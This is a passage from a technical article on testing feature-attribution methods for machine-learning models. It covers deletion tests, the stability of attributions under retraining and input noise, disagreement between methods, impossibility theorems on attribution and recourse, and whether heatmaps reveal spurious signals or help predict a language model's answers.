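| Share of groups removed | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Share of words removed | 1.75 | 1.25 |

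Counting groups favours the sentence with the larger total effect, which suits someone choosing which document to remove. Counting words favours the sentence with more effect per word, which suits someone shortening a prompt. A method that scores regions should also have to beat a control of random regions of the same sizes and similar shapes, because Song and colleagues' results with rectangles show that random blocks do far more damage than the same number of random pixels.

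Redundant parts of an input can make an accurate attribution score look wrong. In the email thread that gave the flight's date twice, deleting either statement alone changed nothing, so a deletion curve stays flat until both are gone. A ranking that puts one statement first and the other last gets a poor result, although its first choice contains the answer. Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when only the top-ranked parts remain. This ranking does well on that test because the model can still answer from one statement.

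A hierarchical attribution can pass a deletion test at one level and fail it at another. Suppose a model uses only the first of four tiles in an image region, and the partition explainer reaches its limit on model runs before splitting the region. It gives the region a score of 1 and each tile a score of 0.25. Deleting the region lowers the output by 1, which matches the region's score. But deleting the first tile also lowers the output by 1, and deleting any other tile changes nothing, so all four tile scores are wrong.

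Scores can also be exact for single words but wrong for phrases. In "not very good", adding the occlusion scores for "very" and "good" predicts a change of −3, but deleting both words changes the output by −2.

HEDGE passed the test at the bottom of its tree, but that result doesn't show whether the scores for the phrases above are faithful. Predicted and measured changes need to be compared at each level. They also need to be compared at each join, both with and without the surrounding words. If a tree gives "very" and "good" an interaction of +1, that value is correct only for the phrase by itself, because the sign reverses when "not" is present.

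### A minimum set of tests

No single measure can replace the others. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly, so the method that scored best on one measure often scored worst on another. The following set of measures covers the main ways an attribution can go wrong, and it doesn't require retraining a network hundreds of times.

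| Test | What passing establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sum check, for methods that promise completeness | The scores have the right total for the stated baseline | Whether the individual scores are right |
| Random weights, with maps compared in the form that users see | The scores depend on what the model learned | Whether they describe it correctly |
| Planted shortcut, after confirming that the model uses it | The method finds a known dependence of this kind | Whether it finds more complicated ones |
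| Deletion and insertion with at least two baselines, against random parts of the same size | The ranking predicts the effect of these alterations better than chance | Whether it holds for other alterations |
| Predicted against measured changes at every level shown | The sizes of the scores are right for the removals tested | Whether they hold in other contexts |

The random-weight and shortcut tests evaluate a method, so a team can run them once for each type of model and task. The other three evaluate a particular explanation and need repeating for every input that matters. Someone with only API access to a model usually can't randomize its weights and has to rely on removal tests and randomization results from a similar open model.

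## When attributions change though the decision does not

An attribution that passes every test on one run can still change on the next. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant, and debt has the highest attribution score. After the bank retrains the model on the same records, the new model still refuses the applicant, but income has the highest score. The cause could be the retraining, a small correction to the applicant's file, random sampling in the attribution method, or a switch to another method. An analyst can separate these causes by varying one at a time.

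| Possible cause | What to vary | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The method's random seed | Model, input, method |
| The input | Noise or wording that should not matter | Model, method, seed |
| The model | The random seed used in training | Training data, input, method |
| The method | The attribution method | Model, input, baseline |

It makes sense to check sampling first, because if two runs on the same input give different attributions, a difference in attributions between two inputs means little.

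### Measuring the difference

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists when they would say that two explanations disagree. Twenty-one said when the top features differ, 19 when the signs differ, and 18 when the top features are in a different order. All but one thought that the sizes of scores from different methods could not be compared, so the study's measures ignore size and compare which features are near the top, in what order, and with which signs.

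These measures can give very different results for the same pair of attributions. For "not very good", the Shapley values are −3.17, −0.17 and +0.33, and the occlusion scores are −6, −1 and −2. Both methods rank the words in the same order by absolute size ("not", "good", "very"), but they give "good" opposite signs, so they agree on the sign of only one of the top two words. A study that reports only the order of absolute scores would miss this disagreement.

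### Sampling error

A method that estimates Shapley values from random orders gives slightly different scores on each run. The typical error is $s/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of orders and $s$ is the standard deviation of the feature's contribution across orders. For "good" in the three-word example, the contributions range from −2 to +3, and $s$ is 2.05.

| Random orders | Typical error for "good" | Chance of a negative score |
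|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | About 30% |
| 100 | 0.21 | About 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | Almost none |

Halving the error takes four times as many model runs. With 20 words instead of three, 100 orders take about 1,900 runs. Fewer runs are enough for some scores. With ten orders, the typical error for "not" is 0.72, so its score of −3.17 is almost certainly negative.

Sampling each order together with its reverse can greatly reduce the error. "Good" contributes −2 in the order "not, very, good" and +2 in the reverse order, so much of the variation cancels within the pair. Five such pairs give a typical error of 0.21, as small as that from 100 separately sampled orders, with a tenth of the computation. The gain is smaller when a feature's contributions in the two orders do not offset each other.

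Occlusion and IG with fixed steps involve no sampling, so repeating them normally gives the same scores. Those scores can still be inaccurate, since IG with too few steps makes the same numerical error every time.

### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, added random noise to 512 photographs that a small image network had classified correctly, moving every pixel value up or down by 8 (about 3% of the range if pixels run from 0 to 255). The predicted labels stayed the same, and the network's confidence barely changed. But with each of the attribution methods tested, gradients, IG and DeepLIFT, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

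Two unrelated maps of a 224-by-224 photograph would share only about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels, so these maps still had much in common. Their overall shape stayed much the same, and the changes were mostly local. A reader who looks at regions may therefore notice little change, even though most of the top pixels are different. People can also deliberately alter attributions without changing the prediction, and IG was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

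Ghorbani and colleagues trace the instability to the curvature of the model's surface. If the input moves by a small amount $\delta$, the gradient changes by approximately

$$\nabla F(x + \delta) - \nabla F(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same everywhere. Two curved or bent functions show what can happen otherwise. The output is 1.1 in every row, and the IG baseline is $(0, 0)$.

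| Model | Input | Gradient | IG scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$ | $(1, 1.1)$ | 1.1 and 1 | 0.55 and 0.55 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | $(1.1, 1)$ | 1 and 1.1 | 0.55 and 0.55 |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | $(1, 1.1)$ | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1.1 |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | $(1.1, 1)$ | 1 and 0 | 1.1 and 0 |

Averaging the gradients along the line removes the change for the product but not for the maximum, because the two inputs' lines lie entirely on opposite sides of the maximum's bend.

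The number of features matters too. Take a model $g(w \cdot x)$ with 10,000 pixels, where every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Moving each pixel by $\varepsilon$ at random typically changes $w \cdot x$ by about $\varepsilon$. If each pixel moves in the direction of its own weight, the total change is $100\varepsilon$, and the slopes can change much more. This fits Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that attributions were more stable for the small images of CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet photographs. In this model, however, every slope changes by the same factor, so the ranking of the pixels stays the same. Changing the ranking requires a model that combines several such units, as real networks do.

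### When the attribution should change

Suppose a machine takes temperatures $x_1$ and $x_2$ from two sensors and reports the higher one, $\max(x_1, x_2)$. The second sensor determines the output at $(1, 1.1)$, and the first determines it at $(1.1, 1)$. Giving each sensor a score of 0.55 at both inputs would make the attributions more stable, but it would hide which sensor determined the output.

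Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their own results. A gradient map measures the network's sensitivity at one input, so the maps for two nearby inputs can both be correct even if they look nothing alike. The maps then differ because the network behaves differently at the two inputs. Likewise, an attribution meant to show people what to change to get a different decision sometimes has to differ sharply between two similar applicants.

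Comparing the changes predicted from the attributions with the measured changes at each input helps to show whether the model or the method caused the attributions to differ. If the predictions hold at both inputs, the model behaves differently at each. If they fail at one input, the attribution there is suspect.

Stability by itself is therefore a poor goal. ACD's pixel rankings, for instance, stayed fairly similar even under attacks that changed the prediction.

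### Smoothing and regularized training

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 1.1)$, the gradient without noise is $(0, 1)$. Adding noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each variable changes the average to $(0.24, 0.76)$, and a standard deviation of 0.5 changes it to $(0.44, 0.56)$. At $(1.1, 1)$ the two values in each pair are swapped, so the attributions change less between the two points as the noise increases.

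Smoothing makes attributions less faithful to the model. Raising $x_1$ slightly at $(1, 1.1)$ does not change the output, yet the smoothed slope for $x_1$ is as high as 0.44. The smoothed slope describes a neighbourhood of inputs, whose size the analyst has to choose. Using fifty noisy copies also takes 50 gradient calculations and brings back sampling error. With noise of 0.5, roughly one run in five would put the two features in the wrong order.

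Another option is to train a model whose attributions are stable, as Chen and colleagues do in *Robust Attribution Regularization*. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the software searches among slightly altered copies $x'$ for the one that changes the attribution of the loss $\ell$ most. It then adjusts the network to reduce

$$\ell(x, y) + \lambda \max_{x'} \lVert \mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x') \rVert_1$$

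The second term adds up the absolute IG scores between the two images, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The table gives results for photographs of flowers. The overlap compares IG maps before and after alterations chosen to change the map but not the prediction.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Overlap of top 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 8.1% |
| For stable predictions | 83.8% | 55.9% |
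| For stable attributions | 85.3% | 64.7% |
| For both | 82.4% | 66.3% |

Training only for stable predictions gave most of the improvement. The attribution penalty gave a larger one and reduced accuracy by only 1.5 points here, but by 5.7 points on photographs of clothing.

The training is also difficult because changing a network's gradients requires second derivatives, and it became very unstable as networks got deeper. On handwritten digits, the penalty was still between 10 and 20 when training stopped, while the ordinary loss was about 1. Chen and colleagues also say that a stable attribution need not be correct. Regularized training produces a new model, so it doesn't help explain a model that a bank already uses.

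### Two columns that always agree

Retraining can change an attribution even if every prediction stays the same. In the earlier table, each applicant's salary appears in two columns, here $x_1$ and $x_2$. Suppose the model is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. Since the two columns are equal, the output is the salary for any such weights. For a salary of 1 and a baseline of 0, IG, the Shapley value and occlusion all give the scores $w_1$ and $w_2$.

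| Weights | Output | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 and −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

An applicant who saw the scores in the last row would think that one record of their salary had counted against them. But every row is correct for its own model, and no amount of this kind of data can show which model is best.

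The training procedure may determine which weights the model learns. A penalty on the squares of the weights favours 0.5 and 0.5, because that pair has the smallest sum of squares. A penalty on their absolute values is the same for the first three rows, so the result depends on incidental details of the software.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) generalize the problem in a May preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*. They require a feature ranking to match each model's scores, stay the same after retraining and put one feature of every pair first. If one training run ranks $x_1$ higher and another ranks $x_2$ higher, no ranking can meet all three requirements, because any fixed order contradicts one of the runs. They call the third requirement completeness, but it is unrelated to the axiom of the same name, which requires scores to add up.

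If two features are interchangeable, each is equally likely to rank above the other after training, so two runs disagree about their order half the time. To see how often this happens in real models, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on 30 measurements of breast tumours using XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees one after another. Two of the measurements, of perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its order flipped only 2% of the time, so high correlation alone is not enough to make a ranking unstable.

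Of the 435 pairs of measurements, 37% flipped more than a tenth of the time. But each model also had its own test set, and the share fell to 23% when the researchers used the same test set throughout. Most of the rankings are based on scores averaged over many cases, so the flip rates do not directly apply to explanations of single decisions. The researchers argue that, assuming independence, scores for single cases are at least as unstable.

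### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues reduce flips by training several models with different random seeds and averaging their scores. On artificial data, averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. Resampling the scores of a single model left the rate unchanged, which confirms that sampling error was not the cause.

If the gap between two features' scores averages $\Delta$ over retrained models, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, keeping the chance of a reversed order below 5% requires averaging about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models. For perimeter and area, the formula gives 120. Averages of 25 models still reversed the order 30% of the time. The reported rate for averages of 50 is 0, but the study had only 50 models, so there was probably just one such average.

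Averaging does not produce ties by itself. Suppose that 13 of 25 models give the salary in $x_1$ all the credit and 12 give it to $x_2$. The averages are 0.52 and 0.48, so $x_1$ ranks first, and another 25 models could easily reverse the order. A tie comes from a further rule, which divides the average gap by its standard error:

$$Z = \frac{|\text{average gap}|}{\sigma / \sqrt{M}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of models, and the two features count as tied if $Z$ is below 1.96. In the example, $Z$ is about 0.2. With very few models, $Z$ can also fall below 1.96 for features that really differ, so a report of a tie should include the number of models used.

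Reporting a tie also leaves out information about the model in use. If the bank's model uses only $x_1$, an error in $x_1$ will change its decisions but an error in $x_2$ won't. Scores of 0.52 and 0.48 don't show this difference. Caraker and colleagues accept this loss of information and advise people who debug a particular model to report its own scores as well, with a warning.

The bank could avoid the mismatch by using the average prediction of all 25 models. By linearity, the average of the signed scores is then the correct attribution for the combined model, but Caraker and colleagues average absolute scores instead. Training 25 copies is practical for boosted trees but hardly practical for a large language model.

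### Scoring correlated features together

Scoring the two salary columns as one group gives a stable result from a single model and keeps salary from looking unimportant. If ten columns repeated the same salary and shared its score of 1 equally, each would get 0.1 and rank below an unrelated column with 0.2. Miroshnikov and colleagues describe this drop in rank for useful but repetitive features.

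Adding up the members' scores does not always give a stable group score. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ both record whether a salary exceeds some limit, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let $x_3$ record whether the applicant has savings. The models $x_1 x_3$ and $x_1 x_2 x_3$ agree on every real applicant. For an applicant with a 1 in all three columns and a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are as follows:

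| Model | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum for salary | Salary as one player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_3$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1 x_2 x_3$ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The score for salary is the same in both models only if the two columns are treated as one player in the calculation. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that such group scores are stable when the groups are independent of one another. For sums of ordinary Shapley values, stability also requires a model without interactions between groups. If people with high salaries usually have savings, the groups are not independent, and retraining may still move credit between salary and savings. Grouping also has the same drawback as a tie, because a group score does not show which column the model uses.

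### How a changed merge spreads through a tree

When a hierarchy is built from the model's behaviour, a small change in the interaction scores can change which words are grouped together. Suppose software groups a four-word sentence by repeatedly joining the neighbours with the strongest interaction. Only neighbouring words interact, and the scores are 0.50 for words 1 and 2, 0.47 for words 2 and 3, and 0.48 for words 3 and 4. The software joins words 1 and 2, then words 3 and 4. If a small change to the input raises the score for words 2 and 3 to 0.52, the software joins those two first, and neither of the original pairs forms a group.

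| Interaction of words 2 and 3 | First merge | Second merge | Last merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 1–2 with 3–4 |
| 0.52 | 2 and 3 | 1 with 2–3 | 1–3 with 4 |

A change of 0.05 replaced every group between the single words and the whole sentence. In general, one changed merge can alter every node above it until both trees contain the same group again. If the method scores each phrase separately, groups that appear in both trees keep their scores. With Owen values, the changed tree can also alter the scores of single words.

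An analyst can rebuild the tree for 20 slightly altered inputs and count how often each group appears. A group that appears in 19 of the trees is safe to show, but one that appears in 11 probably reflects a near tie. In that case, joining the three words in a single step would be more accurate than choosing a pair. For tables, grouping highly correlated columns before the search begins keeps them together when the model is retrained. A tree based on grammar avoids the problem.

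### Disagreement between methods

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on two tabular datasets, one set of news articles, and one set of photographs. They used enough samples for the sampling-based methods to converge, so sampling error explains little of what they found.

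On a tabular dataset of criminal defendants, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and IG agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Much of this disagreement probably comes from the multiplication. The slope per unit and the total contribution are different quantities and can rank features differently, as they did for $3x_1 + x_2$. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices like this, including the baseline and what counts as an absent feature.

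Agreement was worse for text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling method for Shapley values, on image regions, but 0.001 between IG and SmoothGrad on pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the parts being scored may affect agreement. But the region scores and pixel scores also came from different methods, and both region methods fit a linear model to masked copies of the image. Running the same two methods at both levels would be a fairer test.

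In more recent tests on language models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that even changing the scalarizer noticeably changed the ranking. Some methods also give less stable rankings than others when the model is retrained. On the tumour data, Caraker and colleagues found that the order of 41% of feature pairs was unstable with Shapley values, compared with 91% for permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a column worsens the model's performance.

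Practitioners have no agreed way to resolve such conflicts. In a separate survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or gave no way of deciding. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that controls how much. Explanations that agree are easier to read, but methods with similar designs can make the same error.

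It is better to write down what each method measures before comparing the results. If an analyst wants to know the effect of deleting a document, the occlusion score measures that directly, and a different IG score is no reason to doubt it. If two programs estimate Shapley values from the same baseline and still disagree after many samples, at least one of them has a mistake.

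## Deciding what an attribution can be used for

Two methods can agree on a score that doesn't answer the user's question. For example, three models with a single feature $x$ might each output 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 2$. Every complete method then gives $x$ a score of 1 for all three models.

| Model | Score of $x$ | Output at $x = 2$ | Output at $x = 2.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
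| $\min(x, 1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Rises as $2x$ up to $x = 1.5$, then falls with a slope of −4 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

A small increase in $x$ leaves the first output unchanged, raises the second and lowers the third. The score of 1 correctly describes the whole move from 0 to 2, but it can't be used to predict the effect of the next small step.

### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) prove that this problem is general. They treat the user as someone running a statistical test. The user sees only the attribution and has to choose between two hypotheses about how the output responds to a feature near the input, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls.

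Two numbers describe how good the user's rule is. Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis. For every complete and linear attribution method and every rule,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin instead of using the attribution gives 0.5 for each, which also adds up to 1. The last two models in the table show why no rule can do better. $x$ has a score of 1 in both, so a user who answers "rises" with probability $p$ on seeing this score is right with probability $p$ for $x/2$ and $1 - p$ for the third model.

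Completeness and linearity guarantee that such pairs exist. Linearity here means only that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature must get the score it would get if its function were the whole model. By completeness, that score is the function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline, so the values in between don't affect it. We can therefore keep the model's behaviour near the input fixed and still produce any score we like by changing its output at the baseline. Each model below equals $x/2$ between 1.5 and 2.5, and a straight line joins that stretch to the output at the baseline.

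| Output at $x = 0$ | Slope from 0 to 1.5 | Slope at $x = 2$ | Score of $x$ at $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.17 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | −3.5 | 0.5 | −5 |

The theorem has two assumptions. First, at least part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave as hypothesised near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but linear models don't.

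IG and the Shapley value are both complete and linear. Changing IG's path doesn't avoid the problem, because every path gives the same scores on a sum of single-feature functions. The Owen value and occlusion also give those scores, so they fail on the same pairs of models. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to sets of features, so adding up the scores of a group doesn't avoid the problem either.

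Moving the baseline does help. With a baseline of 1.9, $x$ gets scores of 0, 0.05 and −0.4 in the three models at the start, and the signs match the change in each model's output as $x$ rises to 2. But when only one feature differs from the baseline, completeness makes its score equal to the difference between two outputs, which the user could get by running the model twice.

The plain gradient can show only whether a tiny change in a feature moves the output noticeably. For any single model, it is reliable within a small enough neighbourhood of the input. Bilodeau and colleagues state this guarantee with one neighbourhood size for a whole class of models, but their proof lets the size depend on the model. A ReLU network can be flat at the input and bend just beyond it, so a user who knows only the slope can't tell how far from the input it holds.

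The scores are still correct despite the theorem, since each score in the rows above is exactly the change in output from the baseline. The theorem also doesn't cover every question, because occlusion still measures exactly what happens when a feature returns to its baseline value. Finally, the theorem concerns continuous features, or at least features with more than a few values, while a word is either present or absent.

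A similar failure occurs with words, because the +0.33 for "good" in the three-word example did not predict the effect of deleting it. For the same reason, Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. A rule that helps in some combinations of rules and harms in others can also average zero.

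### How often the scores mislead in practice

A worst case gives little information about how often users go wrong, so Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages. They consider simple models such as $ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain the output at $x = 1$. If the baselines average 0 and their squares average between 1/2 and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs for more than 28% of the models. The published statement leaves out the condition that the baselines average 0, but without it the share can be much lower. With a single baseline of 0.8, the signs differ for only about 2% of the models.

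The researchers then trained ten small networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image collections. For 20 test examples per network, they raised and lowered one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They checked whether the attributions predicted if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images, where each feature was a single pixel, all the methods were close to guessing.

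The first test was unnecessarily hard on SHAP and IG because it took a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. Suppose the model is simply $x$, the input is −1 and the baseline is 0. IG gives a score of −1, since moving from 0 to −1 lowers the output by 1. Under the test, this score counts as a prediction that raising $x$ lowers the output, which is wrong even for this linear model. Dividing the score by the input minus the baseline, which is also −1, gives the average slope, 1, and correctly predicts that raising $x$ raises the output.

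This probably explains why IG did worse with the data average as its baseline than with each feature's minimum, which no input can fall below. But even with the minimum, IG was often close to chance, so the misreading can't be the whole explanation. For pictures of digits, IG also can't show which black pixels the network is sensitive to, since they all score 0 with a black baseline.

### Asking the model directly

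Running the model on changed inputs avoids the theorem because the user no longer relies on the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough random queries can reach any desired accuracy if there is a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change.

Suppose a loan model's output can't change by more than 0.02 for each €1,000 of income. An auditor wants to know whether raising income by up to €50,000 has no effect at all or changes the output by at least 0.1 somewhere in that range. If the change reaches 0.1, the limit on steepness means the output must differ from its original value over a stretch of at least €5,000. One random query then has at least a 10% chance of finding the effect, and 44 random queries have at least a 99% chance. Ten evenly spaced queries, €5,000 apart, are certain to find it.

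The number of model runs that direct queries need grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. In the researchers' example, detecting with over 90% sensitivity whether ten pixels of a watermark affect the output takes roughly 20,000 runs. The limit on how steeply the output can change is also rarely known for a real network. Direct queries are therefore best when the user already has a few features in mind, and an attribution can help to choose those features.

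### Why stable advice is not always possible

A person whose application fails usually wants to know what to change. Researchers use the term recourse for a change within the person's power that would lead to a better decision. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that for some models no attribution method can meet two requirements at once. Whenever recourse exists, the attribution should point towards a change that works. It should also be robust, meaning that it varies continuously as the input changes.

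The paper's running example is a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. Let $d$ be the person's average brightness minus the background's. The site accepts a picture if $d^2$ is at least 1, and a user can change $d$ by at most 1.5.

| $d$ | Raise $d$ by up to 1.5 | Lower $d$ by up to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | Fails, reaching only 0.7 | Works |
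| 0 | Works | Works |
| 0.8 | Works | Fails, reaching only −0.7 |

The attribution has to be negative at −0.8 and positive at 0.8. If it never jumps, it must equal 0 somewhere in between. A user with a score of 0 gets no advice, even though every user in between could get their picture accepted by moving $d$ in at least one direction.

The general theorem is that, for any measure of benefit that depends only on the model's outputs, some continuous model has this problem. The example shows that the model can be simple. In a test with small grey-scale pictures, Fokkema and colleagues found a rejected picture for which IG, SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP all produced flat maps, so following any of them would have left the contrast unchanged.

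Their counterexample for IG uses $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$, a baseline of 0 and a user who wants to lower the output. The function peaks at 0, so the IG score is negative everywhere else. It is −0.63 at both $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. A user who takes a negative score as advice to lower $x$ will reduce the output if they start at $x = -1$, but will move towards the peak and increase it if they start at $x = 1$.

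Part of this failure again comes from reading a contribution as a direction. Dividing by the distance from the baseline gives average slopes of −0.63 at $x = 1$ and +0.63 at $x = -1$, both of which point in the right direction for this user. At $x = 0$, however, the slope is 0 even though moving in either direction would lower the output, and by the theorem no continuous fix is possible.

A counterfactual explanation gives up robustness instead. It shows the user the nearest input with the desired outcome, so it always points to a change that works if one is within reach. Suppose a model rejects every point inside a circle. Two almost identical applicants, one just left of the centre and one just right of it, get opposite advice because each is directed to the nearest point outside the circle.

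Fokkema and colleagues discuss several ways around the conflict:

- **Accept the jumps.** In ordinary yes/no decisions, the points with two equally near ways out form a set of zero volume. But everyone close to such a point has a near neighbour who gets very different advice, so the number of people affected may not be small.
- **Restrict the model.** If every mixture of two accepted inputs is also accepted, the nearest accepted input is always unique and moves continuously. Linear classifiers satisfy this, but few neural networks would.
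- **Change the features.** In the photo example, "increase the contrast" is the same advice on both sides of $d = 0$. Someone has to find such a feature first, and the user still needs to know how to change it.
- **List all the options.** A user with $d = 0$ could see both "lighten the person" and "darken the person". The list can change more gradually than a single recommendation.

They prioritize recourse over robustness when a choice is necessary. For someone whose application was rejected, a list of options is probably the best of the four, since it needs no special model and lets the person choose the easiest change.

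The theorem by Fokkema and colleagues applies to every attribution method, but the conflict it describes arises only near places where the advice has to switch. The construction by Bilodeau and colleagues works at any input, though only for methods that are complete and linear.

### Finding a fault nobody has named

Developers often use heatmaps to look for spurious signals, features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this works when the developer doesn't know what to look for.

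They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In the training images of one class they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched more than 85% of the predictions to that class, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. They then compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity, on which identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. The results for IG and the hospital tag were as follows:

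| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, against an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Sound network on tagged images, against the same ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Faulty network against sound network, on untagged images | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

On the dog photographs, IG's maps resembled the ideal map almost equally whether or not the network relied on the tag. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a sound network relied on it. Blank areas shared by the maps may account for some of the similarity, but the other three attribution methods had the same problem. For the blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew about the signal.

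The last row represents a developer who has only ordinary, untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning in this case, but IG's figures support that only weakly. By their own rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so the two networks' maps did differ. A developer would still find a difference hard to use, because they normally have no sound copy for comparison, and retraining a sound network can also change its maps. Comparing two sound networks would show how much difference to expect.

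The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only one of the two groups heard in advance about possible spurious signals. The study used SmoothGrad for attribution, not IG.

| Explanation | Median for faulty model, no warning | Median for faulty model, with warning |
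|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The heatmaps made people somewhat more cautious, but a median of 3 is only the middle of the scale. The only group that tended to reject the faulty model had both a warning and an explanation that scored named concepts, such as the planted signal. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, another 2022 paper, is more optimistic and proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the signal is unknown.

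Heatmaps are more useful when a signal is visible and already under suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the signal and explaining the score of the class it is supposed to favour. Even then, a heatmap that highlights the signal is only a reason to test the network further, because sound networks can produce heatmaps very similar to those of networks that rely on the signal.

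### Predicting a language model's next answer

Explanations might also help people predict what a model will do on other inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with a language model as the reader. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. MExGen then found the most important sentence or word in the passage, and a template turned the result into text such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the sentence.

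A judge, GPT-5-mini, saw the first question, the model's answer and the explanation, then predicted the same model's answer to a second question about the passage. The table shows the change in the percentage of exactly correct predictions, compared with when the judge saw no explanation, over 1,204 question pairs.

| Explanation | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
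| Top sentence and its top word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Top evidence, rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| The model's own reasoning, written before its answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Sentences helped far more than words, but this may not be a reason to score larger groups, because sentences also gave the judge more to read, an average of about 36 words compared with 10. The prompts printed in the paper don't include the passage, so a quoted sentence may help simply by supplying text that contains the second answer.

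Hong and Roth partly control for this by quoting random sentences. For Llama-3, a random sentence raised accuracy by only 4.5 points, so the attribution seemed to select more useful sentences. But the top sentence usually contains the answer to the first question, and it may tell the judge more about the passage than a random sentence does. Giving the judge the whole passage in every condition would separate its knowledge of the text from its knowledge of the model.

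Other results also suggest caution. Adding the top word to the top sentence roughly halved Llama-3's gain, even though the judge still had the full sentence. The wording of the explanation must therefore affect the judge in ways unrelated to the evidence. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the gain from Llama-3's top sentences fell from 16.9 points to 3.9. When the researchers instead trained a smaller model to imitate each of the three, learning from the top sentences changed its accuracy by −1.0 to +0.2 points.

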